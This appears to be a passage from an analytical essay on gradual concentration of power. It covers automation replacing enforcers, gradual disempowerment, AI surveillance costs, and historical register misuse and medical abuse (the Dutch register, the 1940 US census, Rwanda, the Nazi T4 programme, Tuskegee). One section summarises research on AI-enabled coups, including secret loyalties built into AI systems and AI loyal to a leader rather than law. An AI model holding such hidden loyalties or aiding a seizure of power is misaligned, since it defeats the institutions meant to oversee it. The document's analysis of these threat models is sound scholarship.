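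The labour argument is that automation can remove a government's need for large numbers of people to enforce its orders. Suppose holding a capital city against protesters takes 60,000 members of a security force of 100,000. If more than 40,000 refuse, the government loses. If machines take over half the work, the government needs only 30,000 people, so more than 70,000 have to refuse. If machines do 90% of the work, it needs only 6,000, so it can hold the city even if 94,000 refuse, and it can choose the most loyal members for the job.

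Nobody loses a legal right as a government buys drones and software for its forces. Each purchase may be sensible, and even popular if it keeps police officers out of danger. The public might not find out how much protection it has lost until the government gives an order that its forces would once have refused. This argument therefore doesn't require people to come to accept repression, and it doesn't require a baseline shift.

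Technological control requires machines that reliably do what the ruler wants and people who keep building, repairing and supplying them. Automation reduces the number of people who can refuse, but it may give a few engineers more power than any ordinary soldier had.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. The title refers to a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work they do in each. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. Elections are the visible way citizens keep a government serving their interests, but Kulveit and colleagues think the government's dependence on its citizens may matter even more.

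One argument concerns tax revenue. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If AI systems come to do most of the work, taxes on their output could replace taxes on wages, and that reason would weaken. The government would then resemble a rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue and can use it to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

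The evidence on whether oil promotes dictatorship is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, some back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to do so. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did become an obstacle to democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of the revenue from foreign companies. Even if Andersen and Ross are right, Norway suggests that a country that is already democratic when the money arrives can stay democratic. Most rich countries facing automation would also start as democracies.

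Governments also depend on their security forces. Soldiers can refuse particular orders, and if a government badly harms the people they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. As a last resort, the public can revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of these checks by replacing soldiers and by letting the state predict unrest and shut it down early. They also argue that if AI systems draft and interpret legislation, officials will have less room for human judgement, and citizens may no longer understand the rules well enough to challenge them.

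Governments would have ordinary reasons to do all this. AI administrators may be cheaper and faster, they don't take bribes or build a power base, and a country that refuses them may fall behind its rivals. The result could look like good government for a long time, with less crime, better services and regular elections. It resembles Tocqueville's mild despotism, except that his citizens have lost the ability to govern themselves, while citizens under AI administration may still have that ability but no bargaining power.

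One objection is that different parts of society would correct each other. If wages collapsed, voters could make the state share out the profits. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people who live on state payments depend even more on the state, just as the state comes to depend less on them. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compared this kind of objection to a shell game, in which people asked about the economy point to the state, and people asked about the state point somewhere else. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes such correction for granted, but it doesn't show that voters would fail. In the early stages they would still have their full legal powers, and could use them to guarantee incomes or to require human officers in the police.

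Critics can also point out that people will have their own AI systems, which could warn them and bargain for them if the systems serve them faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues list such delegates as a possible remedy, but they don't think it is enough for each system to obey its user. Even if every company got exactly what it asked for, competition between companies could still displace people. They also expect limits on AI to cost money, so countries that adopt them alone may lose power to countries that don't. The argument is therefore much weaker if large countries can agree on limits.

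### Accumulated damage and regimes that last

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover, can build up gradually. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse. Many other writers imagine a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine.

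She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Separate monitoring projects have spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because they think someone may be watching. Manipulation, insecure devices and mass unemployment also cause harm. Then a cyberattack cuts the power across three continents, and markets and public order break down. Elsewhere in the paper, she describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

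Kasirzadeh calls this a boiling frog scenario, but it includes a blackout across three continents, which is a highly visible break. Her hypothesis is about why a society might not survive a shock, so it has little bearing on the fourth claim, that no rupture is needed. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, she replies that the modern world is closely connected and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted all of it. The pandemic shows how fast damage can spread, but not that recovery would be impossible, and most economies did recover from it. She answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by proposing that researchers monitor how close societies are to critical thresholds. However, she leaves others to set those thresholds, so for now it's hard to say what observation would count against her hypothesis.

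Writing for Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century were short-lived or softened when a leader died, and asked whether this was inherent to tyranny or just luck. He thought succession was the main obstacle to a lasting tyranny. A regime survives only if its next leaders still believe in it, he argued, but to keep up with freer rivals it has to expose those leaders to demoralising outside influences. He therefore most feared technology that would help with succession, and a world government, which would leave no freer countries for comparison.

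80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, extends this to AI in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. It lists three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, internal resistance and failed succession. A large lead in AI could let one state dominate the others. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could crush resistance. An AI system could also keep enforcing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death, so the regime would not need a loyal successor.

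All of this has to go right for the regime, and most versions begin with an obvious conquest or seizure of power. In a less visible version, countries build strong international institutions to control dangerous technology, and totalitarians slowly take over those institutions. Two estimates of the risk are little more than considered opinions. In a passage he reposted on Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

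In *The totalitarian threat*, the chapter this passage comes from, Caplan also argued that the regimes which killed over 100 million civilians needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to try to remake human nature. A ruler who only wanted to stay in office could therefore be much less violent, and much less likely to provide the shock that Mayer's colleague was waiting for.

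### What it costs to watch everyone

Close surveillance used to take a great deal of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of about 16.4 million people, or one staff member or informer for every 60 inhabitants. At the same rate, the United States, with about 340 million people, would need 1.9 million full-time staff and 3.7 million informers.

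A language model can do some of this work for very little money. Suppose a model reads roughly 20,000 English words a day about each person, which is more than most people say aloud in a day. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 20,000 words is about 27,000 tokens, or 9.9 million tokens per person over a year. In 2025, Google was already charging just ten cents per million tokens of text input to a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that price, the reading would cost about one dollar per person per year. More capable models cost more.

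| Price per million tokens | Cost per person per year | Cost per year for 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.99 | $335 million |
| $1 | $9.86 | $3.4 billion |
| $5 | $49 | $17 billion |

For comparison, the Stasi's full-time staff would have cost about $280 per inhabitant per year, at $50,000 each. The model's own notes add only about seven cents per person per year, at 500 tokens a day and 40 cents per million tokens.

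But these sums cover only analysis, which used to be a very large obstacle to surveillance but was not the only one. The government must first get hold of the text. The Stasi's informers were valuable mainly because they had access to what people said among friends, and a language model can't read a conversation that nobody recorded or an encrypted message that the government can't open. The sums also leave out the cost of turning speech into text, checking the model's mistakes, and arresting people.

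In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) argues that much of people's protection from surveillance came from states' inability to analyse everything they collected. Ball, who worked on *The Guardian*'s reporting of the Snowden documents, recalls that the NSA collected far more than it could analyse. When it had to justify its programme to Congress, the only result it could cite was a single $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. London is full of cameras, but mostly nobody watches the recordings. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, told Ball that individual rights survive for now "solely on the basis of the good fortune of incompetence".

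If these arguments are right, anyone who relaxed after 2013 because little harm had followed drew the wrong conclusion. If the data was harmless mainly because nobody could read it all, the lack of harm then is weak evidence of what will happen now that machines can. Police forces and intelligence agencies have already begun to use these machines.

Lazar overstates the case with "solely", though. An NSA analyst didn't need AI to look up whom a politician or journalist had been calling. Since the oversight board found no significant intentional misuse, rules and professional habits must have provided some of the protection. Incompetence better explains why governments didn't watch everyone than why the NSA didn't use its records against a few chosen opponents.

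### False alarms, insiders and coups

Automated reading also produces many false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 people in a country the size of East Germany, or 1,640 people, are organising resistance. A model that flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else would flag 1,476 organisers and about 164,000 other people, so only one flagged person in 112 would be an organiser. Investigating them all would again require a large human staff.

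Having a better model reread the flagged files helps. If it has the same error rates as the first model and its mistakes are independent, about 1,330 organisers and 1,640 innocent people remain on the list. Real mistakes would overlap, because the second model may well flag some of the same jokes. How much the errors matter also depends on the government. One that has to prove its cases in court will struggle with a list on which more than half the names are wrong. A dictator might detain all 3,000 people, and the fear of being listed by mistake could keep many others quiet.

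Insiders threaten a dictator more than crowds do. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War, and found that insiders removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Reading every citizen's messages does little to stop a defence minister who plans a coup in person. Watching a few hundred senior people more closely might help, and automation could reduce how many of them the ruler needs. But the ruler would still depend on whoever controls the AI systems, and they would become the new insiders.

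Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes the concentration of power as an accumulative risk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from much the same argument about labour but describes a sudden seizure of power. Coups have needed the cooperation of many people, whom advanced AI could replace. Davidson and his colleagues worry about military and government systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, secret loyalties built into AI systems during development, and a small group gaining exclusive access to the most capable systems. Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful systems so that they can check one another.

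A coup of this kind would be a visible break, though the preparations might be gradual, as an army replaced its soldiers over ten or twenty years for ordinary military reasons. The people waiting for one great shocking occasion would get it, and might all come out to protest on the same day, as the crowd in Leipzig did. But there might be no commanders who could decide not to attack them, as there were in Leipzig.

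## Historical cases: population registers built for ordinary purposes

A population register is an official, continuously updated list of a place's residents and their addresses. Governments keep registers for taxes, elections and statistics. Dutch officials spent ninety years building one for such purposes, and German occupiers then used it to find Jews. People who warn about modern databases often cite this case, along with the use of the 1940 census against Japanese Americans and of identity cards in the Rwandan genocide.

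### The Dutch register before the war

From 1 January 1850, every Dutch municipality had to keep a register of its residents, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Population register data* (2017). The International Institute of Social History's *HSN Data Sources* describes how clerks used a double page for each household to record everyone's birth, occupation and religion. Municipalities switched to a card for each family between 1910 and 1920, and to a card for each person around the end of the 1930s.

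The registers recorded religion from the beginning, but clerks gradually became able to use that information more easily. To list a town's Jews from bound volumes, someone had to read every page. Once each person had a separate card, a clerk could pull out the relevant cards, mark them and copy them.

The two officials behind the new cards were H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistics office, and Jacob Lentz, an inspector of the registers. In *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, Methorst and Lentz (1936) described a register as a collection of "paper people" who stand in for the real ones and give the authorities whatever information they want. Two years later Methorst wrote that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal work and help social research. DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, which discusses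 a biography of Lentz, adds that Methorst also wanted statistics for the "improvement" of the population, a common idea when racial theories were respectable. His purpose was therefore less innocent than administrative efficiency, though still very far from what the occupiers did.

### Occupation, registration and deportation

Germany invaded on 10 May 1940 and the Dutch army surrendered five days later. The government fled abroad, leaving senior civil servants with instructions to stay and work with the occupiers in the interests of the population.

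In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi in charge of the occupied Netherlands, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. The Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* explains that municipal clerks added the answers to the existing cards and attached a tab to each so they could find it easily. By August, officials had counted 160,820 registrations, including 140,552 people they classed as fully Jewish. Hardly anyone refused. The authorities had presented registration as a formality, and refusing may also have seemed pointless to people whose religion was already in the register.

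Lentz also designed an identity card, which everyone aged 15 or over had to have from April 1941. It carried a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews. Before the war, identity papers had been optional in the Netherlands, according to the Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. The card therefore came in all at once under foreign occupation, unlike the population register, which was built up quietly before the war.

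Lentz's office took months to compile a central catalogue of Jews. The German security police didn't want to wait, so they told municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists. The local offices complied, so decentralisation offered little protection in 1941. After the war, the Dutch still kept their register decentralised as a safeguard.

Deportations to the death camps began in July 1942. The Germans deported about 107,000 Jews and murdered about 102,000 of them, according to the educational site Lernen aus der Geschichte.

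On 27 March 1943, nine members of a resistance group disguised themselves as policemen, overpowered the guards at the Amsterdam population register and set off explosives among the files. The group forged identity cards, and a forgery was only safe if nobody could check it against the register. The Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* calls the attack a partial success. It destroyed only 15% of the data, but the archive was out of use for a long time, and sympathetic civil servants used the confusion to insert false entries. The Germans shot almost all the attackers and their helpers. They had already deported most of the Dutch Jews by April 1944, when six bombers destroyed the identity card archive in The Hague. The bombing killed 59 employees, some of whom had been secretly sabotaging the checks.

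People living under the occupation could not realistically undo the register, so for them this was lock-in until the occupation ended. In 1946 the central authorities told municipalities to send in the cards marked with a J for destruction. The Dutch kept the register, but shortly after the war they removed religion from both it and the census (Seltzer and Anderson 2001, *The Dark Side of Numbers*).

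### Why so many Dutch Jews died

The Dutch case is famous partly because a much larger share of Jews died there than in neighbouring countries. The historians Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, give these approximate figures:

| Country | Jewish population | Killed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38% |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% |

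The historian Johan Blom gave most weight to the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its nearly complete register and its hard-to-forge identity card. He argued that the Belgians and the French had a tradition of evading the authorities and that their registers were less efficient. But Belgium had kept a population register since 1847, three years longer than the Netherlands, so if registers mattered, it was because of how complete they were and how officials used them.

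Griffioen and Zeller stress who was in charge of each occupied country. Hitler gave the Netherlands a civilian regime full of committed Nazis, and the German police controlled the deportations there almost alone. Generals ran Belgium and occupied France, and their first concern was the war. In France, the antisemitic Vichy government at first helped the Germans deport more Jews than they could have managed by themselves, but in October 1942, after protests from the churches, it stopped making large-scale arrests for the Germans. Local police had arrested two in three of the Jews deported from France, against one in four in the Netherlands. Although its police took the largest part in the arrests, France had the lowest share of deaths of the three countries, partly because its government could also refuse to help.

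Their account also includes a comparison that comes close to testing gradualism. In February 1941, German police violently seized about 400 Jewish men in Amsterdam in front of their neighbours, and the city went on strike. After that, the occupiers avoided open violence. They issued new restrictions every month and granted tens of thousands of exemptions from deportation, which they later cancelled one by one. In Belgium, the police relied on violent raids, and the remaining Jews quickly went into hiding. If this is right, small steps and deception limited the kind of resistance that visible violence provoked. But these steps worked after an invasion had already put the perpetrators in power.

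Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, doubts most national explanations of the survival rate, including the one based on Jewish Council exemptions and Jewish passivity. More than 93% of the Council employees and relatives who still had exemptions in April 1943 lived in Amsterdam, so exemptions can't explain much elsewhere. Jews were also less passive than this explanation suggests. From September 1942, about half of those ordered to report for transport didn't appear, although they risked being sent to a concentration camp known to mean certain death.

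Croes and Peter Tammes matched wartime municipal lists against a book of the dead, which gave them survival rates for 306 municipalities. About 25% of the Jews on Amsterdam's list survived, compared with 52% in Enschede, 67% in Zeist and 12% in Winschoten. Survival also varied in Belgium, from 63% in Brussels to 35% in Antwerp. Since Dutch officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, Croes concludes that registration can't explain the differences in survival.

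He is right that registration didn't make anyone's death certain, but his conclusion goes too far. Suppose a complete register cut the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in every town. Survival would fall from 80% to 60% in one town and from 40% to 20% in another. The gap between them would still be 40 points, even though the register had led to many deaths in both. Comparing towns within one country therefore can't detect the effect of a register they all had. The three countries differed in several possible causes at once, so comparing them can't isolate the register's effect either.

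As more direct evidence, Seltzer and Anderson write that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, which they think is best explained by many refugees avoiding registration. Croes's data fit this poorly, since he found no national difference in death rates between German and Dutch Jews, and about 14,500 German Jews did register.

Croes's preferred explanation is the hunt for people in hiding. At least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands, and he estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them, against at most 8,240 in Belgium, where a similar number hid. Griffioen and Zeller think the Dutch figure was closer to a third of those in hiding. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis caught, for a bounty, about 8,370 Jews, not all of them in hiding. Hunters like these needed tips and betrayals more than a card index, though the index helped the police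 expose false papers. The register probably made the killing easier, but nobody has shown by how much.

### The 1940 census and the internment of Japanese Americans

The American case involves a census, which records people only once every ten years. In 1910 President William Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with taxation, the army or law enforcement, and that nobody could be harmed by answering. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) describes how officials during the First World War decided that the proclamation did not have the force of law and used the answers to prosecute men who hadn't registered for the draft. In 1922 the head of the Census Bureau admitted that it regularly gave tax officials children's ages to help them enforce a tax on businesses that used child labour. In 1929 Congress wrote confidentiality for people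 who answered the census into law.

The 1940 US census recorded each person's race. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau released the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the army counts for small districts on the West Coast. It later supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent one of its most senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the evacuation. The government interned about 120,000 people.

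The counts and maps named no one, but Kenneth Prewitt, a later director of the Census Bureau, told LAist in *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that they showed the authorities which blocks to go to. Although the confidentiality law protected each person's answers, authorities rounding people up by ancestry needed only to know where the group lived.

On 27 March 1942, Congress suspended the confidentiality of individuals' census answers through Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give census records to other agencies for use in the war. The Census Bureau had helped lobby for the law, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007), and its director had signalled before the bill reached Congress that he was willing to ignore the old rules. An official statement printed in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* (Okamura,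 1981) conceded that Congress had suspended confidentiality "with little debate", but said there was no evidence that officials had released identifiable answers as a result.

In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson reported finding such a release. In August 1943 the Secret Service, while investigating threats to the president, asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington, and the bureau supplied the names within seven days. Seltzer told reporters that this speed suggested a well-established routine, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. His suspicion is reasonable, but the two researchers found no evidence of named lists of Japanese Americans from other areas. Section 1402 made the release legal.

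The internment didn't depend on suspending the confidentiality law. The army had its first district counts two months before Congress suspended it, and the only proven list of names covered a city on the other side of the country. Unlike the powers in Higgs's ratchet, the suspension ended completely in 1947, and in 1976 Congress removed most of the remaining authority to release individual answers.

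### Rwanda's ethnic identity papers

Belgium, which ruled Rwanda after the First World War, began issuing identity papers there around 1930. *Rwanda*, a study of identity papers under Belgian rule, describes them as booklets of 16 to 24 pages, issued during a census of able-bodied men mainly to identify people and check that they had paid their taxes. The booklets, which popular accounts usually call cards, recorded whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa as one entry among many. Vervust (2012), in *The Relative Importance of Ethnicity, Class and Race in Colonial Rwanda*, found that class often mattered more than ethnic labels in colonial administration. Still, the Belgians favoured the Tutsi on pseudoscientific racial grounds, and registration helped to fix categories that had been fairly loose.

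Rwanda became independent in 1962 under a Hutu-led government, which kept the ethnic labels and put them on identity cards. For decades in peacetime, officials used them to keep Tutsi out of the army and government posts, and a quota reserved 90% of places in education and employment for Hutu, according to the Rwandan news site KT Press.

Civil war began in Rwanda in 1990. In April 1994, after the president's plane was shot down, Hutu extremists took control of the government and organised the murder of the Tutsi. Militias at roadblocks checked identity cards for ethnicity. One survivor, Chantal Mukamana, told KT Press that she chewed up her card at a roadblock so that the killers couldn't read it. Local offices had also sent the capital monthly population figures and annual lists of residents by ethnicity, which the organisers used to plan the killings. When Seltzer and Anderson wrote in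 2001, nobody had worked out in detail how much this information contributed to the killings.

### Quiet building and sudden misuse

| Records | Created | Stated purpose | First misused by | Rupture in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population register | From 1850; one card per person by about 1940 | Municipal administration, statistics, social research | German occupiers and Dutch officials, 1941 | Yes, the invasion of May 1940 |
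| 1940 US census | 1940 | Statistics | Census Bureau and army, 1941–42 | An attack and a war, but no change of government or constitution |
| Rwandan ethnic records | From about 1930 | Identification and tax | Colonial officials favouring Tutsi, 1930s; later governments against Tutsi | Not before the first discrimination; civil war and a seizure of power before the 1994 killings |

These cases suggest that records build up quietly and that their worst use follows an invasion, a war or a seizure of power, a pattern that can be tested on other cases. The Dutch had recorded religion for about ninety years before anyone used the records to hunt people, and the occupiers ordered the registration of Jews within eight months. The pattern supports the claim that the means of harm arrive in steps, though the American data came from a single count. It weakens the claim that such harm can occur without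 a political rupture.

The United States is the hardest case to classify. Pearl Harbor was a public shock with a clear date, but elections and courts continued, and the same officials who had promised confidentiality helped the army. The survival of democracy is therefore not enough to keep registers safe. Seltzer and Anderson found that the statisticians involved in such cases usually acted less from ideology than from professional zeal and a wish to advance their agencies, much like the German medical scientists who taught racial hygiene for the chance to turn their theories into policy.

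Choosing cases by severity also makes ruptures such as war look more necessary than they are, because most genocides and mass internments happen during wars. Smaller abuses in the same countries did not require a rupture. American officials shared children's ages in peacetime, and Rwandan officials enforced ethnic quotas for years. South Africa may be a larger exception, since no invasion preceded its Population Registration Act, which F. W. de Klerk, the country's last white president, called the "cornerstone" of apartheid. But that register served racial classification from the start, so it was never an ordinary one put to a new use.

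We also can't tell from these cases how dangerous an ordinary register is. Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented cases of misuse or attempted misuse, but six belong to the Holocaust, so they are closer to one case than to six independent ones. We also have to weigh them against the registers that nobody used for persecution, including the many that exist today, and the identity card schemes that governments abandoned. Denmark had kept a population register since 1924 when Germany occupied it, yet most of its Jews escaped to Sweden in 1943. On the other hand, the Washington list stayed hidden for 64 years, so other misuse may still be unknown.

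A determined government can find people without a register. In 1835 the US War Department carried out a special census of the Eastern Cherokee as part of their expulsion from their land. But a government without a register has to send people out to count, which takes time and gives its targets some warning, whereas clerks in the Netherlands already had the register cards.

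## Historical cases: states that abused scientific research

Governments have also turned doctors and scientists against people in their care. Unlike registry clerks, doctors had professional standards by which they could judge their actions. Leo Alexander, an Austrian-born American psychiatrist who advised the prosecution at the trial of Nazi doctors in Nuremberg in 1946 and 1947, made the best-known argument that doctors came to commit abuses by small steps.

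In *Medical Science Under Dictatorship*, Alexander (1949) wrote that everyone who investigated the Nazi medical crimes could see that they "had started from small beginnings". By his account, doctors first accepted that some severely and chronically ill people had lives not worth living, then gradually extended this judgement to the socially unproductive, political opponents, unwanted races and finally all non-Germans.

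### From sterilisation to the death camps

Nazi Germany began with a public measure, a law of 14 July 1933 that required doctors to report patients with supposedly hereditary conditions, including schizophrenia and severe alcoholism. A court of one lawyer and two doctors decided in secret whether each patient should be sterilised, and the police could use force to carry out the decision. *The Holocaust, medicine and becoming a physician* puts the number of people sterilised at about 350,000, and other estimates reach 400,000.

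The Nazi killing of disabled people began in secret in 1939. A father had written to Hitler asking for the death of his severely disabled son, and Hitler agreed. Hospitals then had to report disabled newborns, and doctors killed more than 5,000 of them by starvation or injection, according to *Euthanasia and assisted suicide*. In October 1939 Hitler authorised the killing of adult patients and backdated the document to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland.

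Institutions filled in a short questionnaire on each long-term patient who couldn't work. Psychiatrists, most of them professors, decided from the form alone who would die. Alexander found that one psychiatrist judged 2,109 forms between 14 November and 1 December 1940, or about 117 a day.

By August 1941 the programme, known as T4 after its Berlin address, had gassed about 70,000 people. Hitler then halted the gassing, three weeks after the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen had condemned the killings from the pulpit. Historians disagree about how much the sermon mattered, since T4 had also reached its planned number of victims. The order did not cover the killing of children, and local killings continued until the end of the war, as *Euthanasia tactics* points out. Alexander gives the total reported at Nuremberg, 275,000 deaths. Most of the victims died of hunger, drugs or shooting outside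 the killing centres, although he places all the deaths inside them.

About a hundred T4 men went on to run the death camps of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where they used gas chambers to murder at least 1.5 million Jews. This is the best evidence for Alexander's argument. It also fits Volokh's point about lowered costs, since the regime already had people who knew how to gas a roomful of victims and had shown they were willing to do it.

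### Objections to Alexander's account

Alexander's account doesn't fit the order of events well. He describes persecution spreading from the sick to political opponents and then to other races, but the regime persecuted all of these groups from its first months. The medical associations began pushing out their Jewish members in March 1933, and by July the regime was holding 26,700 people in "protective custody". In September 1939, months before T4 gassed its first patients, SS units were shooting Polish teachers, priests and Jews. Later killers took their method from T4, but they had hated Jews long before it began.

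Hitler's aims were radical before he took power. At a party rally in 1929 he said that if a million children were born in Germany each year and 700,000 or 800,000 of the weakest people were removed, the country might end up stronger. One of the heads of T4 testified after the war that in 1935 Hitler had talked of postponing the killing of patients until wartime, when he expected less opposition.

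*Not a Slippery Slope or Sudden Subversion* (Hanauske-Abel, 1996) is the most direct attack on Alexander. Hanauske-Abel reviewed the leading German medical journals of 1933 and concluded that the profession had changed within months. On 21 March the elected head of the two largest medical associations telegraphed Hitler to place them at his service. Two days later the associations decided to act against their Jewish members, four weeks before the first state decree against Jewish doctors. In August a continuing-education article for doctors in the main professional journal used the phrase "extermination of life not worth living". Hanauske-Abel also rejects the excuse, long popular with German medical officials, that a few hundred Nazis had taken over an unwilling profession.

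His documents show that many doctors knew what was happening and were trying to speed it up. They are weaker evidence that there was no gradual build-up. He studied little more than one year, and his earliest evidence includes a petition from November 1932 in which the same associations asked the democratic government for a sterilisation law. Two German professors, Karl Binding and Alfred Hoche, had argued for killing incurable patients as early as 1920. Respected people had therefore discussed such ideas openly for years, and the change in 1933 was that a dictatorship was willing to act on them.

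Some parts of the programme did advance by steps, though sometimes to manage a shortage of staff rather than to prevent resistance. *The Medical Professional Elimination Program* cites the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who argued that the regime removed Jewish doctors gradually because removing them all at once would have devastated German medicine. In the first year, the number of Jewish doctors allowed to treat insured patients fell from 5,308 to 3,641.

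Even after years of propaganda, not all ordinary Germans accepted this. In 1937 the Nazi head of the medical profession complained to Hitler of an "almost psychotic fear" of the sterilisation law. Alexander quotes a judge's letter about the killing centre at Hadamar, where children called out as the buses passed that more people were going to be gassed, and local people shunned the staff. (He dates the letter to December 1939, but the gas chamber at Hadamar didn't open until January 1941.) The judge also wrote that people were waiting for a law to ensure the programme spared senile old people, which suggests that some would have accepted the killing if it had limits.

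Alexander thought that doctors could have stopped all this by refusing the first step. He cited the Netherlands, where in December 1941 the German occupiers issued a mild-sounding order that made it doctors' public duty to keep people fit for work. The Dutch doctors refused, handed in their licences, and held out even after the Germans sent 100 of them to concentration camps. Their refusal was impressive, but the invasion had already given them good reason to distrust the Germans' intentions. Even so, the invasion did not stop Dutch clerks from marking the population register for the same occupiers.

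The United States is a better test of whether the attitude Alexander feared leads to killing. According to *Psychiatry during the Nazi era*, the *American Journal of Psychiatry* printed a debate in 1942 about killing children with severe intellectual disabilities. Foster Kennedy, a professor of neurology at Cornell, argued in favour, but no American killing programme followed. Alexander also warned in 1949 that hospitals were already favouring patients who were likely to recover. Hospitals still weigh prognosis, and none has become a killing centre. An idea like Kennedy's seems to lead to killing only when a government wants to use it and can silence those who object.

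### Tuskegee

A smaller abuse lasted much longer in the United States, even though the country was a democracy. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in black men in Macon County, Alabama, around the town of Tuskegee. It chose 399 men with the disease and 201 without, according to CDC's *The Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments.

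*Racism and Research* (Brandt, 1978), a historian's reconstruction of the Tuskegee syphilis study from letters in the National Archives, shows that its planners meant it to last six months. They would examine the men, take X-rays and finish with a spinal tap to see whether the disease had reached the nervous system. A letter to the men described this painful test as their "last chance for special free treatment". To keep the men coming, the doctors gave them ineffective mercury ointment and some small doses of a real drug. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* gives a slightly different account of the study's origins, in which the work started as treatment and the doctors switched to observation when costs rose.

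Syphilis could be treated effectively well before penicillin. A leading 1933 textbook by J. E. Moore estimated that in latent syphilis, the stage without symptoms, existing drugs cut the risk of progression, relapse or death from 25–30% to about 5%. Moore had called an earlier Norwegian study of untreated patients "a never-to-be-repeated human experiment". Yet he advised the Tuskegee doctors, on the grounds that syphilis in black people was "almost a different disease".

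In the summer of 1933, Raymond Vonderlehr, who ran the fieldwork, suggested following the existing subjects for another five to ten years, and the doctors extended the study. A colleague replied that "we have no further interest in these patients until they die", because only autopsies would settle what the disease had done. The doctors then moved from withholding treatment to preventing it. In 1934 they asked local black doctors not to treat the men. In 1941 the army drafted some of the men and ordered them to start treatment, so the Public Health Service sent the draft board a list of 256 men to exempt, and the board agreed.

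Penicillin was becoming the standard treatment for syphilis by 1943, but the Public Health Service didn't offer it to the men in the Tuskegee study. By 1952 only 7.5% had managed to get an adequate dose on their own. The study had become far harder to defend, although the doctors were running it as before. As with bulk interception, a review of new decisions alone would have missed this change.

None of this was secret from the medical profession. The first paper appeared in 1936, and others followed every four to six years. One reported that the men with syphilis were nearly twice as likely to have died as the men without it. Another, in 1955, found that syphilis had directly killed just over 30% of the infected men whom doctors had autopsied.

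Hardly anyone objected to the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a heart specialist in Detroit, read one of its papers and wrote to a co-author that he was astounded. She noted that it was the first letter of its kind and that she did not plan to answer it. The next year Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee in San Francisco who had overheard a colleague discussing the study, wrote to officials at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which by then ran it. They summoned him to Atlanta in 1967 and reprimanded him, as Stobbe (2024) recounts in *Tuskegee syphilis study whistleblower dies at age 86*. Buxtun, whose family had left Czechoslovakia after the Nazis occupied it, compared the study with Nazi experiments.

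In 1969 a CDC panel of doctors discussed whether to end the Tuskegee syphilis study. One member wanted to stop it and treat the men, but the rest preferred to continue. An official conceded in a memo that nothing learned from the study would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis", but still recommended continuing. Buxtun gave documents to the Associated Press, which published the story on 25 July 1972, and the government ended the study about four months later. When the story appeared, 74 of the men were still alive. Syphilis had directly killed at least 28, and perhaps more than 100.

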